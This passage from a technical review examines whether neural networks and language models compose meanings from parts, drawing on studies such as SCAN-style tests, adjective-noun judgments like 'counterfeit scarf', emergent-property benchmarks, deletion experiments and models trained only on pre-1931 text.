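Because networks can fail in such different ways, *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separates compositionality into five properties and provides a test for each. The tests use an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. Instructions can be nested, so "append swap F G H , repeat I J" gives H G F I J I J.

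**Systematicity** is the ability to combine known parts that never appeared together in training. One experiment removed four pairs of adjacent instructions from training, such as "swap repeat", but kept each instruction in other combinations. Similarly, "counterfeit scarf" would test systematicity in a model that had read about counterfeit watches and ordinary scarves.

**Productivity** is the ability to handle longer inputs than any in training. A model might correctly interpret "counterfeit scarf" but misinterpret "the insurer of the warehouse of the importer of counterfeit scarves". Failing on the longer phrase would not show that the model lacked the concept of a counterfeit scarf.

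**Substitutivity** means that replacing a word with a synonym leaves the answer unchanged. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether a counterfeit scarf keeps a neck warm but "no" for an imitation scarf, its answers probably depend on the wording. In the harder version of the test, one of the two synonyms appears only in very short training examples.

**Localism** is the degree to which a network works out the inner parts of an instruction before combining them. The test compared a network's answer to a whole instruction with its answer when it had to process the inner parts first. In arithmetic, replacing (2 + 3) with 5 never changes the result of a larger sum. In language, the meaning of a phrase can depend on the words around it. A doll's counterfeit scarf won't keep a person's neck warm, so a model that always worked out the meaning of "counterfeit scarf" first would sometimes be wrong.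 A low score therefore describes how a model combines parts and is not necessarily a fault.

**Overgeneralisation** means applying a rule where the training data contradicts it, as when a child says "goed". Hupkes and colleagues added exceptions to the training data and checked whether networks still followed the general rule. For example, a model might have read recipes for Welsh rabbit, which is cheese on toast, and still describe it as an animal from Wales. That mistake would be good evidence that the model had combined the meanings of the two words.

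The team tested a recurrent network, a Transformer and a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in small windows. A perfect score is 1 on the ordinary task and on the systematicity and productivity tests. For substitutivity and localism, the score is the share of answers that stayed the same. A higher overgeneralisation score means the model applied the rule more often.

| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
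|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, synonyms in similar contexts | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, one synonym only in short examples | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The Transformer got 92% of the ordinary test set right, and those instructions were all new. Its score fell to 72% when the team withheld particular pairs, so testing only on random new instructions would have overestimated the network's ability to recombine parts. The team did not tune the networks for the task and presents the scores as an illustration of the tests, not as a ranking of the three designs.

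### Variety of combinations

The number of different combinations in which a part appears can matter more than the number of examples. The clearest evidence comes from images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to name two attributes of a picture, such as its colour and shape. With n possible values for each attribute, there are n² combinations. They trained the network on k combinations for each value and tested it on the rest.

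When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, the network was almost perfect on familiar combinations. On new combinations of colour and handwritten digit, its accuracy at naming the digit fell by around 78 percentage points, which left it less accurate than random guessing among three digits. This is presumably because the network had learned which digit never appeared in each colour.

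More pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. When each value appeared in only one combination, quadrupling the training set still left accuracy on new combinations 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. However, extra data had little chance to help in this setup. If every red thing in training is a square, the network can infer the shape from the colour, and more red squares won't correct that. The stronger evidence is that performance improved when the team increased the number of values while keeping the training set the same size.

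Accuracy on new combinations also depended heavily on the share of combinations included in training. With fewer than 10%, the network did no better than chance. With 25% to 75%, it reached 60% to 80% accuracy, and above 75% it passed 90% on most of the image sets. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

The network's activations changed as well. At high variety, the activation for a picture came close to a sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. Suppose a network with this structure has seen a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. It can place a blue square by addition and subtraction:

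blue square = blue circle + (red square − red circle)

Red cancels out in the brackets, leaving the difference between a square and a circle. Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the sums are exact and the vectors sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a classifier to handle all the others. Large pretrained image models only partly achieve this. When the team applied the method to CLIP and DINOv2, at least one of them scored above 90% on some attribute in every image set, but neither was reliable on all of them.

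SCAN's "jump" is an extreme case of low variety, since the word appears in no combinations. If the result carries over to text, a researcher studying "counterfeit scarf" should count how many different nouns follow "counterfeit" in the corpus, as well as how often the word occurs. A model might learn less about the adjective from a million mentions of counterfeit money than from a few thousand spread over watches, medicines and passports.

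### Training by imitation or by result

The training method also affects how well a model recombines what it has learned. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from worked examples to predict each correct answer token by token. Fu and Liu compared this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete answers and training makes the better ones more likely.

For each question, their model wrote eight answers. In the simpler version, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer 0. The training procedure then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

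advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6 (author's arithmetic). The procedure makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Learning this way from scratch was unstable, so the models first went through supervised fine-tuning.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. CFQ is a benchmark in which the model turns questions into database queries.

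| Benchmark | Llama, supervised | Llama, reinforcement | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement learning was better throughout, though often by only one to three points. A more detailed reward, which gave partial credit for the right parts and the right structure, produced similar results. Fu and Liu also examined the wrong answers on CFQ and another benchmark of database questions. The supervised models' wrong answers contained more three-token sequences that were common in the training answers, which suggests that these models were reusing familiar fragments.

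The gains from reinforcement learning shrink when a model gets several attempts. On SCAN's longer sequences, a supervised model was right 11.0% of the time with one attempt and gave at least one correct answer in ten attempts 23.8% of the time. After reinforcement learning with the simple reward, the figures were 18.6% and 23.8%. So the supervised model could already produce about as many of the correct sequences, and reinforcement learning mainly made them more likely to come first. The formula helps to explain this, because if all eight answers are wrong, they have the same reward and the procedure has no correct answer to reinforce.

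One wrong answer about a counterfeit scarf is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot compose the concept. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should sample several answers and compare them with what guessing would produce.

### Compositional vectors without compositional behaviour

It is tempting to conclude that networks which fail these tests have no compositional structure inside them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give reasons to doubt this. They approximated networks' activations with a formula that pairs each word with its role in the sentence:

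activation ≈ W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a vector for a word and each r is a vector for a role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b stretch and shift the total to match the network's activations. Because the formula ties each word to its role, it gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" different results, whereas adding the word vectors alone would give both the same result.

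The team then used the formula to edit activations in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For example, while the model processed "The spy helped the clever poet", they could move "clever" from the object to the subject and check whether the model behaved as if it had read "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the model responded as predicted about 90% of the time.

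If networks combine words and roles systematically, it is puzzling that they make errors when the word "hedgehog" appears in a new position. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word from the words around it. In a well-known result, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to the vector for "queen". Some researchers have questioned whether this arithmetic works, but the team assumes that it does for the sake of argument.

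Word2vec stores its vectors in a lookup table, and its design does not force related words to have related vectors. Arithmetic on the vectors works only because training adjusts each entry to fit the text. If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, training would not have moved its vector to the right place. The vectors for the words that did appear would still have compositional structure, so one could calculate from them where "queen" should be, but the table's entry for "queen" would be useless.

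The thought experiment shows that one can occur without the other. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether this happens in more complex networks. The thought experiment fits "jump" in SCAN well, because training had barely shaped that word's vector either. It fits "counterfeit scarf" less well, because a Transformer has no entry for the phrase in its embedding table and has to compute an activation from the two words, both of which appeared many times in training. If the model fails on the phrase, the more likely cause is how it combines the words.

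The team's evidence cannot settle this question either. They withheld some pairs of words and roles when fitting the formula, but the networks had already seen those pairs in training. The formula's success on the withheld pairs therefore shows that the networks encode familiar combinations in a regular way.

### What an artificial language leaves out

Kim and Linzen doubted that progress on SCAN would carry over to natural language, because SCAN covers little of English grammar. Their grammar covers sentence types that make up 70% to 80% of English sentences in the corpora they cite, but the meanings still follow fixed rules. In SCAN, "twice" does the same thing to every verb, so a network could master SCAN and still fail on adjectives like "counterfeit", whose effect depends on the noun.

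Failure on an artificial language is also hard to generalize to models trained on web text. A network trained only on the artificial language, which sees "jump" only by itself, gets little evidence that it is a verb like "walk". A model trained on the web has seen thousands of verbs, most of which describe actions that can be repeated.

Results from models trained on natural text are hard to interpret. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a model may fail only because composition was not useful enough for fitting its training data, and that it may succeed through memory or a shortcut. Researchers still have to test a web-trained model on real phrases, including awkward ones like "homemade money", to find out how it handles "counterfeit scarf".

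## Do language models work out unread phrases from their parts or by analogy?

To test a web-trained model on real phrases, researchers need a question that people answer fairly consistently, such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" In 2024, Ross and colleagues asked language models questions of this form about 798 adjective-noun pairs. The pairs came from combining 102 nouns with 12 adjectives and dropping the combinations that made no sense. Six of the adjectives, including "homemade" and "tiny", usually leave a thing in its category, while the other six, including "counterfeit" and "fake", can take it out. Twelve people had rated each pair on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

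The models' training text is undisclosed, so C4, a collection of web text, stood in for it. A pair counted as observed if it occurred in C4. A search found no occurrences of 180 pairs, including "counterfeit scarf". People still gave similar ratings to many of these pairs, and overall they disagreed about as much as on common pairs. The models were trained before the ratings were published, so they could not have learned the answers from the ratings dataset.

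### Common pairs and missing pairs

In one experiment, the models read a short story that settled whether, for example, a fake concert was still a concert. In one version, a band claims losses on its tax return from a fake concert that never took place. In another, a political party disguises a fundraiser as a concert and hires a band, and the audience enjoys the music. The researchers took whichever of the five possible answers the model gave the highest probability. Companies that sell access to closed models don't always reveal these probabilities, so the team tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral families.

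Qwen 2 72B gave the intended answer 80% of the time and Llama 3 70B 77%, compared with 79% for people and 40% for random guessing. On missing pairs, Qwen scored 83% and Llama 75%. But the stories covered only six missing pairs, two stories each, so one answer could move a score by eight percentage points (author's arithmetic). The story alone can also be enough to answer the question, since someone who reads that a band played to a happy audience can conclude that there was a concert without working out what "fake concert" means. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2025 follow-up.

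The larger experiment used all 798 pairs without stories. The table gives the percentage of answers within one standard deviation of the average human rating. Common pairs are the most frequent quarter. All the models are versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model or method | Common pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 72B | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 89.2 | 91.1 |
| Mixtral | 80.3 | 75.6 |
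| Llama 3 8B | 73.5 | 78.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 82.4 | 72.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.4 | 26.7 |
| Fixed answer for each type of adjective | 88.1 | 91.2 |

Ross and colleagues conclude that all the models, even the smaller ones, handled missing pairs much like common ones. Their figures support this for Qwen 2 and Llama 3, but the Llama 2 models scored 10 to 19 points lower on the missing pairs. The missing pairs don't seem to have been inherently harder, since the fixed-answer method did slightly better on them.

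That method also shows how lenient the test was. It beat most of the models without looking at the noun, by answering "definitely yes" for every adjective like "homemade" and "unsure" for every adjective like "fake". People disagree so much about fake things that "unsure" is often close enough to their average answer.

### Where the models differed from people

A stricter test compares the whole spread of answers. The team converted the model's probabilities for the five answers into a distribution Q and compared it with the distribution P of human ratings, using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

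divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

M is the average of the two distributions, and each sum runs over the five answers. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Llama 3 70B came closest to the human ratings, with an average of 0.17. It did well on adjectives like "homemade" (0.08) and worse on adjectives like "fake" (0.26). By the team's cut-off of 0.25, its ratings were reasonably close to people's on about 75% of the pairs.

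The team also checked whether the divergence depended on how common a pair was, controlling for adjective type, average human rating and human disagreement, and detected no effect. This is better evidence than the raw scores that Llama 3 70B did not depend on having read the pair, though they ran this check on only one model.

Models made their largest errors on phrases where the adjective had an unusual effect. For "homemade cat", Llama 3 70B favoured "definitely yes" so strongly that its divergence from the human ratings was 1.00, the maximum. "Homemade bus" and "illegal currency" led to similar errors. Models also did worse where people disagreed with each other, and the two largest models seldom used "unsure" as people did. When asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, most models answered "definitely yes", while people tended towards "probably yes".

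People may picture different things when they read the same phrase, so a model's probabilities need not match the proportions of people who give each answer. To imitate this variation, the team had Llama 3 70B write 12 stories about each pair and then rate the pair in each story. The divergence for "homemade cat" fell to 0.33 because the stories included knitted and cardboard cats. Over the whole dataset, though, the method did worse, and only about 61% of pairs met the cut-off.

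A mismatch with human ratings doesn't always mean that a model failed to compose. In some of the stories, Llama wrote about "useful hearts" as the hearts of communities and "false markets" as places with stalls, and it took "counterfeit attack" to mean an attack that used counterfeit websites. In these cases the model did combine the words, but it chose a different sense from the one people had in mind.

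### Copying the answer from a similar pair

These results count against the idea that large models look up the answer for each phrase, but a model could still infer the answer by analogy with a similar phrase, for example by reasoning from counterfeit watches to counterfeit scarves. Some linguists, including Joan Bybee and Ben Ambridge, think people understand new phrases by analogy and don't need composition.

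Ross and colleagues tested this explanation in 2025 by building a program that could only reason by analogy. They gave it the human ratings for 279 common pairs. To rate "counterfeit scarf", the program:

1. listed the nouns most similar to "scarf", such as "watch" and "purse";
2. in one version, also found the adjective most similar to "counterfeit", such as "fake";
3. put these words together and kept up to five of the closest pairs whose ratings it knew;
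4. averaged the ratings of those pairs.

On missing pairs, the best version had a divergence of 0.25 from the human ratings, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. Over the whole dataset it matched Llama's 0.17, but only because it could return the stored ratings for memorised pairs. Without those ratings, its divergence was again 0.25. Results were similar whether the similarity measure came from word vectors, Llama itself or a hand-built dictionary of word relations.

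The program failed badly on "homemade money" (a divergence of 0.81) and "tiny abundance" (0.58). Nearly all the homemade and tiny things in its memory belonged to their noun's category, so it predicted that homemade money was money.

The team then asked people to reason by analogy. For each of 96 pairs, participants said whether they could think of a similar phrase that helped and, if so, used it to answer. After exclusions, 143 participants remained. They found an analogy 56.4% of the time, though nobody found one for "fake impression". Over half of the analogies kept the adjective and changed the noun, as in "knockoff watch" and "knockoff purse". Some were looser, such as one person's comparison of a homemade lake to homemade cookies.

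For most pairs, people who used an analogy gave ratings similar to those of the original participants, who had reasoned however they liked. The average divergence was 0.16. However, the two groups gave very different ratings for "homemade money" and "homemade currency". Their ratings diverged more for pairs where an analogy was harder to find.

Analogy can therefore explain "counterfeit scarf" and many of the other pairs, since an adjective often affects similar nouns in the same way. It works poorly when the noun has an unusual requirement, as money does, and the paper concludes that people need some form of composition for those cases. The evidence is suggestive but statistically weak. The introduction calls the ratings for several pairs significantly different under analogy, but the results section reports that no single pair passed the significance test, because each had at most 12 ratings.

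### Does the analogy test rule out analogy in models?

The best evidence that Llama 3 70B did not reason like the analogy program is that it made different mistakes. The program's divergence on a pair explained only 12% of the variation in Llama's divergence (the paper's conclusion gives 16%), compared with 40% of the variation among people who were told to use analogies. The 12% and 40% figures come from different sets of pairs, but the gap still suggests that Llama was using a different method.

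The program was a weak comparison, however, because it had ratings for only 279 pairs, of which one contained "knockoff" and none contained "unimportant". A language model is trained on an enormous number of phrases and could find much closer analogies. People could also draw on a lifetime of phrases, and when they used analogies on missing pairs, their divergence was 0.14, lower than Llama's 0.17. The team chose those pairs partly because people agreed on them, which may have made them easier. Even so, the result shows that someone with a large enough memory can use analogies to do about as well as Llama.

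Llama's answers on the most informative pairs also count against composition. For "homemade cat" and "homemade bus", as for "homemade money", composition gives a different answer from analogy with homemade cookies. When asked directly, Llama gave the answer that the analogy predicts. It could write a sensible story about a cat made of old T-shirts, so it contained the knowledge it needed, but it didn't use that knowledge in its direct answers.

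Ross and colleagues show that Llama doesn't just average the answers for a few similar words. It could still be using a broader kind of analogy, and they say their results don't prove that it composes.

Broad analogy is also hard to separate from composition. People in the experiment sometimes compared homemade money to counterfeit money, which is a much better comparison than cookies. To prefer it, a person presumably has to know already that what matters about money is who issued it, and anyone who knows that has worked out most of the phrase's meaning from its parts. Similarly, someone who compares a false impression to a wrong interpretation may have worked out what "false impression" means before looking for a similar phrase.

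### Compounds made of two nouns

An adjective such as "counterfeit" partly indicates how it changes a noun. Two nouns side by side give less indication, so the reader has to supply the relation between them. A chocolate bunny is made of chocolate, a chocolate factory makes chocolate, and a chocolate stain is left by chocolate.

Coil and Shwartz (2023), in *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, asked GPT-3 to explain compounds in its own words. Human judges accepted 95.64% of its explanations of 110 established compounds, such as "access road". For 105 rare or new compounds, such as "chocolate crocodile", they accepted 83.81% of GPT-3's explanations and 73.33% of those written by online workers. The workers' figure probably underestimates what people can do, since they earned 12 cents per task and had good reason to hurry. An observed instance is again an occurrence in C4, but this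 test did not require a count of zero, and compounds taken from Twitter could have up to 250 occurrences.

"Chocolate crocodile" is also easy to interpret by analogy, because chocolate bunnies are common. One of GPT-3's wrong answers described a large, aggressive freshwater reptile native to Africa, which fits a crocodile but leaves out the chocolate. A model that ignores one word can still do well on compounds whose meaning is close to that of the other.

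To see whether GPT-3 was copying, Coil and Shwartz searched C4, a corpus of web text, for runs of three, four and five words from its explanations. Correct explanations contained more runs found in C4 than incorrect ones for established compounds, but fewer for rare compounds, so copying seemed less useful for rare ones. Both differences were small. For established compounds, 97% of the runs found in C4 came from correct explanations, and 96% of all explanations were correct. For rare compounds, the figures were 80% and 84%. Whether a run appeared in C4 therefore gave little indication of whether the explanation was right.

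The paper nevertheless concludes that much of GPT-3's success on rare compounds comes from copying definitions or parts of them. Matching short runs of words cannot show this, because any explanation of a chocolate crocodile is likely to contain a phrase like "in the shape of", which is common on the web.

### Properties that neither part has

Membership questions ask only whether a thing stays in its category. A composed concept should also support other inferences, such as what the thing looks like and how it behaves. Psychologists distinguish three kinds of property, which a peeled apple can illustrate:

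- A component property comes from one of the parts. A peeled apple is sweet because apples are sweet.
- A cancelled property belongs to a part but not to the combination. Apples are often red, but a peeled apple isn't.
- An emergent property belongs to the combination, though people wouldn't normally associate it with either part. A peeled apple is white, but people don't usually describe apples as white, and peeling doesn't make most things white.

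Properties that a phrase shares with its parts are a poor test of composition. A model can predict that a peeled apple is sweet from the word "apple" alone. Predicting that it is no longer red requires information about what peeling removes, and predicting that it is white also requires information about what is underneath. A model can't get "white" by ignoring a word or by adding together the typical properties of "peeled" and "apple", because white isn't among them.

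Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark around these distinctions in *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* Their dataset, CCPT, has 12,315 items, each consisting of a phrase, a property and the property's type. Of these, 8,201 are component properties, 2,501 are emergent and 1,613 are cancelled. The team used software to find phrases and suggest properties, and human annotators then labelled the types.

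In one task, a model receives a phrase and has to name an emergent or cancelled property. For "apple on a toothpick", "unstable" is a good emergent property and "delicious" is a bad one. In another, it receives a noun and a property, such as "apple" and "rare", and has to write a phrase, which might be "a blue apple". In a third, it has to identify a property's type.

To score an emergent property, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 1 how strongly the property applies to the noun, to the modifier and to the whole phrase. The score is:

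emergence = phrase rating − the higher of the two part ratings

Negative results count as zero. If "unstable" gets 0.1 for "apple", 0.2 for "toothpick" and 0.8 for the phrase, the score is 0.6, or 60 when multiplied by 100. For a cancelled property, the order of subtraction is reversed. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with human judges' ratings (0.85 on 300 ratings).

The table gives average scores when models answered without special prompting. Reference answers are the ones in the dataset.

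| | Name an emergent property | Name a cancelled property | Write a phrase with an emergent property |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| Students | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| Reference answers | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

Models had the most difficulty writing phrases. GPT-4o's phrases usually had the required property, with an average rating of 69.8 compared with 72.5 for the students' phrases. But one of the parts often had it too. The higher-rated part of each phrase averaged 53.1 for GPT-4o and 36.4 for the students. For example, a model that has to describe a rare apple can write "a scarce apple", which is accurate, but the rarity comes from the word "scarce" rather than from the combination.

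OpenAI's o1 did better than the other models on this task, scoring 32.6 in the paper's table, although the text puts every model at 27 or below. The comparison with people is also less certain because only five students took part, and Song and colleagues reported the best result when more than one completed a test sheet. When the team kept the best of five answers from each model, o1 scored 49.7 and GPT-4o 38.9, both above the students. So the models could produce good phrases, but not reliably on the first attempt.

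Prompting helped a little. In one method, the model gathered ideas related to each part of the phrase, discarded the irrelevant ones and repeated the process up to five times before answering. With a database of everyday facts, this method raised GPT-4o's score from 20.4 to 26.9 for writing phrases and from 55.5 to 63.3 for cancelled properties.

GPT-4o was also poor at telling where a property came from. It chose correctly among four options, one of which was "unrelated", 56.4% of the time. People were correct 81% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o recognised 90% of the emergent properties, but it also called 60% of the component properties emergent. Fewer than half of the properties it labelled emergent were emergent (author's arithmetic).

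All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current systems do.

### From a correct answer to composition

CCPT's phrases are unusual, though a model may still have read them. Among those that occur in Google's collection of digitised books, the words appeared together about half as often as chance would predict (author's arithmetic from the paper's average). But Song and colleagues took every phrase from a real text, searching for sentences that made comparisons with "like" or "as". One example describes an economy "as unstable as an apple on a toothpick". A model trained on that sentence has read both the phrase and the emergent property. Many of the emergent items may therefore have an observed instance in the fullest sense, a passage that names the thing and describes it.

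The table lists other ways in which a model could reach four correct answers. The routes are hypothetical.

| Correct answer | Analogy | General knowledge | A passage about the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A counterfeit scarf is a scarf | A counterfeit watch is a watch | Most phrases that end in "scarf" refer to scarves | A customs report on imitation designer scarves |
| Homemade money is not money | Counterfeit money is not money | Governments control what counts as money | A news story about someone printing banknotes in a garage |
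| A chocolate crocodile is chocolate in the shape of a crocodile | A chocolate bunny | Confectioners mould chocolate into animals | A shop's description of its reptile range |
| An apple on a toothpick is unstable | A pumpkin on a broomstick | Heavy things fall off thin supports | The sentence about the economy |

General knowledge is an alternative explanation to composition only when a model could use it to answer the question without the phrase. To work out that homemade money isn't money, a model needs to know something about money, and using that knowledge is part of composing. But if the model would reject any unusual kind of money, it didn't need to consider the word "homemade".

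Researchers can test whether a model composes a phrase by changing one part at a time. A model that composes "counterfeit scarf" should answer that it keeps a neck warm but is not a safe investment, and should give different answers for "counterfeit medicine" and "paper scarf". Any one of these answers could come from another source, but a whole pattern of correct answers is harder to explain without composition, especially if researchers include questions for which the nearest analogy gives the wrong answer.

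A researcher can also invent an adjective. Suppose a prompt defines a "drummled" object as one soaked in glue and left to dry. A model that can combine this definition with information about scarves and bricks from its training should infer that a drummled scarf is stiff and hard to tie, while a drummled brick is still much like a brick. No training passage can contain the answer under that name, and there are no other drummled things to compare it with. The training data might still include passages about scarves and glue. Because the prompt supplies the adjective's meaning, the test also doesn't show how the model handles adjectives it learned in training.

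A model learns the meaning of a real word such as "counterfeit" from phrases like "counterfeit watch", the same phrases an analogy would use. A researcher therefore can't tell from the model's answers alone whether it extracted a general meaning or still depends on the individual examples. To find out, the researcher would have to change the training data.

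## What can a model reconstruct after every instance has been removed from its training data?

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs instances of a concept is to delete them from the training text, train a new model on the rest, and test it. If the model still handles it, it must have learned the concept from other material. In this section, "observed instance" means whatever the researchers deleted or excluded, from a single sentence pattern to everything written after 1913.

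### Deleting "a beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", where the singular "a" goes with a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested whether a model could learn this pattern without any examples. They found 2,448 cases in a corpus of 100 million words, deleted them, and trained small Transformers from scratch on what remained.

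The test used 2,027 sentences that contained the pattern. People had rated all of them as clearly acceptable, and none of their "a beautiful five days" phrases occurred in the corpus. Each sentence came with four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". To pass, a model had to give the correct version a higher score than all four:

score = (1 ÷ length) × log(probability from the model ÷ probability from word frequencies alone)

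Dividing by the word frequencies stops a version from winning only because its words are common.

Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained without the pattern. The paper gives the chance rate as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as separate coin tosses. But the correct sentence takes part in all four, so random scores would rank it first among the five sentences 20% of the time (author's arithmetic). Both sets of models did much better than either chance rate. Simple programs that only counted runs of two or four words scored 0%, so short word sequences don't explain the result.

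To test whether the models were simply accepting odd word orders, the researchers replaced the deleted phrases with scrambled ones, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on thousands of these passed an equivalent test of the scrambled pattern only 37% of the time. They passed about 43% of the time on the real pattern, despite having no examples of it. Something else in ordinary English must therefore support "a beautiful five days" but not the scrambled version.

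The search for the pattern could have missed some cases, since it found 17 of 18 in a hand-checked sample. Misra and Mahowald therefore simulated an imperfect search by scrambling only 300 of the 2,448 cases, more than they thought the search could have missed. The results barely changed, so a few hundred missed cases probably don't account for the 47%.

### Where the pattern came from

The researchers then also deleted related phrases to find out which ones the models had learned from. Each time, they repeated other text to keep the corpus the same size.

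| Deleted along with the pattern | Occurrences | Effect on the model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases such as "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large drop |
| Plural amounts treated as singular, such as "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" | 571,874 | Large drop |
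| The same amount of unrelated text | 571,874 | Smaller than the large drops |

Deleting the phrases that treat a plural amount as singular made the missing pattern 36.5% less likely on average. Deleting "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although it is only one word away from the test phrase, "a beautiful five days". "A few days" looks less similar to the test phrase but has the same unusual grammar, with "a" before a plural. So surface resemblance was a poor guide to which phrases the models had learned from.

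Examples of the pattern also helped more when they were varied. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 cases in half and trained models on each half. The models trained on more varied adjectives and nouns scored higher on new phrases, which agrees with the image-network results on varied combinations. Varying the numbers made little difference.

This experiment illustrates the method better than it supports any claim about concepts, because the pattern it tests is grammatical. A model can score "a beautiful five days" above "a five beautiful days" without treating the five days as a single period, and the researchers didn't test whether the models could interpret the phrase. The models' scores for phrases like "a blue five pencils" are closer to evidence about meaning. People reject these phrases because "blue" describes each pencil and not the group, and the models also gave them lower scores,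 even after the deletion. But the models could have learned this from which adjectives usually accompany amounts.

The same design would work for "counterfeit scarf". A researcher could delete every passage about fake clothing, train a new model, and ask it whether a counterfeit scarf keeps a neck warm. Deleting counterfeit watches and purses too would show whether the model had relied on them. Even then, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model had a general meaning for "counterfeit" or drew on individual examples. The deletion would also depend on a corpus search, and paraphrases and translations are hard to find.

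### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can train a model on text from before a subject existed instead of searching for every passage about it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases.

To study what talkie could anticipate, the team took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured how surprising the model found each one:

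surprise = −(sum of log₂ probabilities of the tokens) ÷ (length of the text in bytes)

A score of 1 means the model gave each byte a probability of one half on average. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Surprise is a rough measure of whether a model could have predicted an event. A description can be surprising because it contains a new name or a modern turn of phrase, even if the event itself was predictable. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from a test of everyday common sense in the style of the 1800s, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. The new wording lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 54.0% for a modern model, Qwen3-4B, and raised it from 36.2% to 40.0% for their own model, trained on text up to 1913.

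Programming is a better test of composition, because the subject did not exist in 1930 and a computer can check the answers. Levine and colleagues tested a series of old-text models on Python problems, with a few working programs in the prompt as examples. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The models solved far fewer problems than equivalent models trained on the web, though they improved slightly with size. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example.

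In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by copying the function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The team says this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Such ciphers are ancient, so the old training text presumably described how to reverse them, and the prompt supplied the Python. The model still had to connect the two, since no text from 1930 could have shown it how to decode a cipher in Python. But it had 100 attempts, and it could easily have found a one-character change by luck.

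The team also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The two models did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

Errors in the training text may account for the rest of the gap, because software transcribed the old pages from scans and made many mistakes. In a controlled comparison, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. So when talkie fails to write a program, it may lack the modern knowledge, or it may be a weaker model overall.

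### Later text in old corpora

The announcement calls such models "contamination-free by construction", but also reports that modern facts got into talkie's training data. When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier version named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model could give details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

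Luo and colleagues measured this problem more systematically. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.24 for events before its cut-off and 1.60 for later ones. This shows that the cut-off had an effect, but an average over hundreds of events can hide a few that leaked into the training data.

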